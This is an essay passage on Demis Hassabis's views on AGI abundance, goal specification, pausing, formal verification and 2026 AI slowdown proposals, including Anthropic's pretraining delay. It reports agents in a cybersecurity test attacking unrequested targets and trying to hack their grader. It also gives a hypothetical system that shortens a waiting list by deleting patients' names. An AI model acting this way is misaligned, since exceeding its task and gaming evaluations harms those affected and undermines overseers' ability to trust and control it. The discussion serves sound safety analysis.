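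Energy has similar limits. Hassabis told Fry in December 2025 that if fusion made energy almost free, countries could desalinate seawater nearly everywhere and split it to make rocket fuel. But even with cheap fuel, fusion electricity won't be cheap if the reactors are very expensive to build. Solar power, which Hassabis also calls "very promising", already has free fuel, and it became cheap mainly because factories got better at making panels. Its spread now depends heavily on grid connections, storage and planning permission, which are partly political problems.

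Abundance also doesn't determine who receives it, and Hassabis largely agrees with the critics on this point. In StationLM's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis (Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind)* (2025), a transcript of the December interview, he expects that society may need new economic systems. He thinks a universal basic income might be part of the solution, but sees it as an add-on to the present system. He also suggests a scheme in which people vote on how to spend public money, and those whose choices turn out well get more influence next time. That could easily concentrate power among people who were already well informed. At Stanford, he said it would be wrong for a few companies or nations to take the gains and asked how to prevent it, but didn't offer an answer.

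Hassabis's own projects differ in how openly they share their work. DeepMind gave AlphaFold's predictions away, partly because it had trained the system on public data, and worked with an organisation that develops drugs for neglected diseases. Isomorphic keeps its design engine private and has outside investors. Hassabis hopes that profits from treating diseases in rich countries will let Isomorphic develop cures for poor countries without needing a return. This would do a lot of good, but the company would still choose which diseases to work on.

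A further objection is that AI itself uses a lot of energy, which Hassabis doesn't mention in the 2022 excerpts. The closest he comes to a reply is his remark at Stanford that he would worry much more about climate and energy if AI weren't coming. That reply depends on timing, since data centres need electricity now and fusion plants, if they work, will supply it later. AlphaFold itself adds little to the demand. A typical prediction takes about a minute on one graphics processor, which uses roughly as much electricity as a kettle does in six seconds. At that rate, 200 million predictions use about a gigawatt-hour, an hour's output from a large power station. The heavy demand comes from training general models and running them for huge numbers of people, so the objection applies mostly to the plan to reach abundance through AGI.

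## The proposal to pause before AGI

After Hassabis's hopeful answer about abundance, Fry asks what he worries about at night. In *Excerpts on AGI* he says one of his biggest worries is how people will use AI in the years before AGI arrives. This danger doesn't depend on his forecast, because people can misuse systems far short of AGI. A program that finds security holes in software is as useful to a thief as to an engineer who wants to close them. Hassabis leaves the choice between good and bad uses to society and governments, and half a minute later he says he doesn't think society is ready for AGI.

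Hassabis barely touches on loss of control, the danger that a capable system acts against its makers' wishes even when nobody is misusing it. He hints at it when he talks about side effects and knowing a system's limits, but he puts misuse first. By July 2026 he was more direct, writing in his essay on frontier AI that developers will need robust safeguards to keep control of systems that act on their own and improve themselves.

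He also still thought society was unprepared. In *The Day After AGI*, a January 2026 discussion at Davos that the World Economic Forum published, he was surprised that so few economists were studying what happens once AGI arrives. By then he was losing sleep over whether people would still find meaning and purpose, which he suspected might be a harder problem than sharing out the wealth.

### Goals as incentives

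Earlier in the interview, Fry asks whether anyone can give an AI a moral compass. Hassabis prefers to call it a value system, because giving an AI any goal means "effectively incentivizing" it to act in some way. A chess program can have a crude goal, since all it can do is move pieces. A general system has far more options, so its goal ranks actions that its designers never thought about. If a hospital told such a system to shorten the waiting list, it could do so by treating patients faster or by deleting their names. The hospital could forbid the deletions, but it couldn't list every bad shortcut in advance.

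Hassabis asks how a system should think about side effects compared with its main goal. One simple way to write the trade-off is

score = progress on the goal − λ × side effects

where λ is a number that the designers choose. If λ is close to zero, the system ignores the damage it does. If λ is very large, its best option is to do nothing. Someone also has to decide what counts as a side effect.

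He then asks, if the goal is to keep humans happy, "which set of humans", and what happiness means. A policy could make nine people happier by two points each and one person less happy by ten. Total happiness would rise by eight points, but mathematics can't determine whether the total is what matters. This is why he wants help from philosophers and sociologists.

Even after people choose a good goal, they still have to get a system to adopt it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill, but the scoring gave them a reason to hack the grader.

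### What he would pause

When Fry asks whether DeepMind has a responsibility to hit pause, Hassabis says "Potentially". He says he has always imagined that in the middle zone the best thing "might be" to stop pushing up performance, so that people can analyse the systems in minute detail and "maybe even prove things mathematically" about their limits. He hedges too much for this to be a promise. He also shifts the subject slightly, from DeepMind's duty to a project for the whole scientific world.

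Hassabis calls it "Avengers assembled", after the Marvel films in which superheroes join forces. His appeal to Terence Tao to work on this before the Riemann hypothesis was an early attempt at recruitment. It looks right in hindsight, because AI has since helped to prove the hypothesis, while the analysis Hassabis wanted is still largely undone.

### Proving a limit

Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried, while formal verification covers every allowed input. A tiny neural network is enough to show how it works. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and it computes

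h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the output controls a motor and must never exceed 1.5. The quick way to try to prove this is to bound each part separately. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at most 1, so h₁ is at most 1. The expression x₁ + x₂ − 1 is also at most 1, so h₂ is at most 1 and the output is at most 2. This proof is valid, but the bound is too loose to show that the motor is safe.

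The output never exceeds 1. The quick method lets h₁ and h₂ reach their maximum together, but no input can do this, because h₁ is 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which makes h₂ 0. An exact proof checks each case. If both parts are positive, the output is (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. If only one is positive, the output equals that part, which is also at most 1. If neither is positive, the output is 0.

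Two parts that can each be on or off give four cases to check, fifty give about 10¹⁵, and a large language model has far more. Researchers therefore use bounds for bigger networks, but these can become looser with each layer. If the looseness doubled at every layer, the bound after ten layers would be about a thousand times too high. Methods that track how the parts depend on each other help a good deal, but they were first used on networks much smaller than a frontier model.

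The other obstacle, which more computing power wouldn't remove, is that "harmless" isn't a mathematical formula like "the output never exceeds 1.5". Whether a paragraph about chemistry is harmful depends on who reads it and what else they know. Before the mathematicians could state what needs proving, they would need answers to the questions Hassabis wants philosophers to answer.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, makes the most developed case for trying anyway. It proposes three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the specification within that model. This doesn't always require understanding the whole network. For example, an AI running a power grid could submit each plan with a proof that no line will overload, and the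 grid would carry out only plans whose proofs pass the check.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof of this kind applies to a model of the world, so it protects people only as far as the model is accurate. Engineers can model a power grid fairly well, but nobody can model the human body well enough to prove that a new molecule is safe, let alone predict how a country will react to a persuasive message. Dickson seems right about the most frightening cases. Narrower proofs would still be useful, such as a proof that the software isolating an AI during a test has no way out. These proofs take much less work than they did in 2022, because AI can now write millions of lines of checked proof, and the harder part is now deciding what to prove.

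### When to stop

Listeners who discussed the excerpts on LessWrong mostly liked the idea of a pause but doubted the plan. One asked how Hassabis could be sure that his signs would appear before AGI, and early enough to leave time for the work. Another suspected that he was counting on a clear fire alarm. Events have supported their doubts, since AI has arguably met the first of his three signs with the Riemann proof, and no laboratory announced a halt because of it. A sign is only useful as a trigger if people agree beforehand what counts and what they will do, because a company in a race can otherwise decide that it is still too early to pause.

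The first listener also asked why the work should wait. If it was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis, and AGI might be less than a decade away, the mathematicians could have started in 2022. Amodei partly defends waiting. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good reason not to have halted in 2022, but a weaker reason not to have recruited the mathematicians, since verification methods take years to develop and researchers can start on small networks.

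### Google's say in the matter

The most pointed objection was that Hassabis might not have the power to stop anything. Hodson had reported in 2019 that an agreement with Google gave an ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. One commenter thought this board was probably a rubber stamp, and that Google would ignore it once a lot of money was at stake. The commenter compared the agreement to Facebook's promise, when it bought WhatsApp, to keep advertising out of the app. WhatsApp now has advertising, and its founders have left.

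DeepMind's position was already weak when Fry interviewed Hassabis. In May 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that DeepMind's long negotiations for more independence had failed. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the merged laboratory. The commenter returned to say that DeepMind had nominally won but would have to concentrate more on products, and that there was no sign of the safety board. The commenter admitted this was speculation, but it fairly described what followed. At Davos, Hassabis called Google DeepMind the "engine room of Google" and said it was getting used to putting its models into products more and more quickly.

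Google's published rules leave it a lot of discretion. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, lists capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. Google said then that if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would pause further deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise testing. In the September 2025 version, Google commits to reviewing the safety case for a model that has reached one of these levels before releasing it, and before some large-scale uses inside the company. But in February 2025 it had warned that whether it adopted these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

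In August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Nolan reported, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over operations, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions at the laboratory. Kavukcuoglu had already overseen the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models, for more than a year, so Hassabis had probably lost some of his power to halt that work before he changed jobs.

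In April, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of staff to speed up after Anthropic took the lead, according to 凤凰网科技's *外媒曝谷歌AI重组内幕* (2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) describes the company gathering its AI leadership in Mountain View, far from DeepMind's London base.

The commenter was therefore right about who holds the power. As chair, Hassabis can still argue for a pause, but someone else would have to order it. However, there is no known case of him asking for a halt and Google refusing, and it would be unfair to portray him as a cautious scientist whom Google forced into a race. He told the Davos audience that he had always been confident of getting back to the top of the leaderboards, and that the laboratory had needed the intensity of a start-up to do it.

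### From a halt to a negotiation

Hassabis has returned to the idea several times in 2026, with a condition he didn't mention to Fry. At Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he answered, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post quoting the journalist Robert Wright's newsletter. He would like an international equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where the best minds would take the final steps to AGI together. But he added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West is "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

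Wright pointed out that this is easy to say because nobody expects all the competitors to agree soon. That was fair in January, but by July Hassabis had a proposal that would bring an agreement a little closer. He wants the United States to set up a standards body, paid for mostly by the industry, to test frontier models for dangerous abilities and signs of deception. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the American market. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reported that he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and other laboratory heads, and hoped to have the body running before the end of the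 year.

A government-backed body would solve a real problem, since competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law. But it wouldn't by itself bind a Chinese laboratory that doesn't need American customers. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks an international deal to slow down could be harder to reach than the Cold War nuclear treaties. Inspectors can count missiles, but it is hard to tell from outside a data centre whether the work inside is a forbidden training run. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow the whole field, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build them.

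When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Hassabis said the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Amodei's plan is gentler than the pause proposed in 2022, and he says explicitly that pacing doesn't mean halting training. He wants outside evaluators working inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at a global agreement.

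In 2022 Hassabis proposed that scientists stop because they needed time to understand their systems, and he would have used his own sense of strangeness to decide when. In the 2026 version, a public body would decide on the basis of tests. This is an improvement, because the decision does not rely on one man's judgement or his standing at Google. But the July essay no longer includes the ambition to prove things, and tests can reveal a fault without showing that there are none. The slowdown also now depends on agreement among companies and governments, which is much harder to get than a decision by one laboratory.

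"No use" overstates the case against acting alone. A leading company that stops gains time to study its own most capable models, and others may then find it easier to stop too. The usual objection, which is serious, is that the company could lose its lead to someone less careful.

### Anthropic's delay

No frontier lab has paused in the way Hassabis described to Fry, though Anthropic has come closest. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said he wished he had Hassabis's longer timeline. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, told him he could just slow down, he replied that he couldn't while geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. He later announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January.

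The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic wants to use it to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical staff have moved from work on capabilities to projects such as alignment. Ortutay (2026) writes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

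As in Hassabis's pause, a company is holding back more capable systems to work on safety. But this pause covers one stage of one company's work, and Amodei still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He considers six weeks very substantial given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Outsiders can't easily check that, though the evaluators who now work inside Anthropic perhaps could.

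Some critics want much more than this. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious. He then wants to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than America's lead.

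Anthropic has also promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving AI. The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about this in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), comparing it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's own model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because the wait applies to each new model, but research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Even the 60-day wait that Amodei suggests for the whole industry would gain only about four months, well short of the extra year or two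 that he says could greatly reduce the risk.
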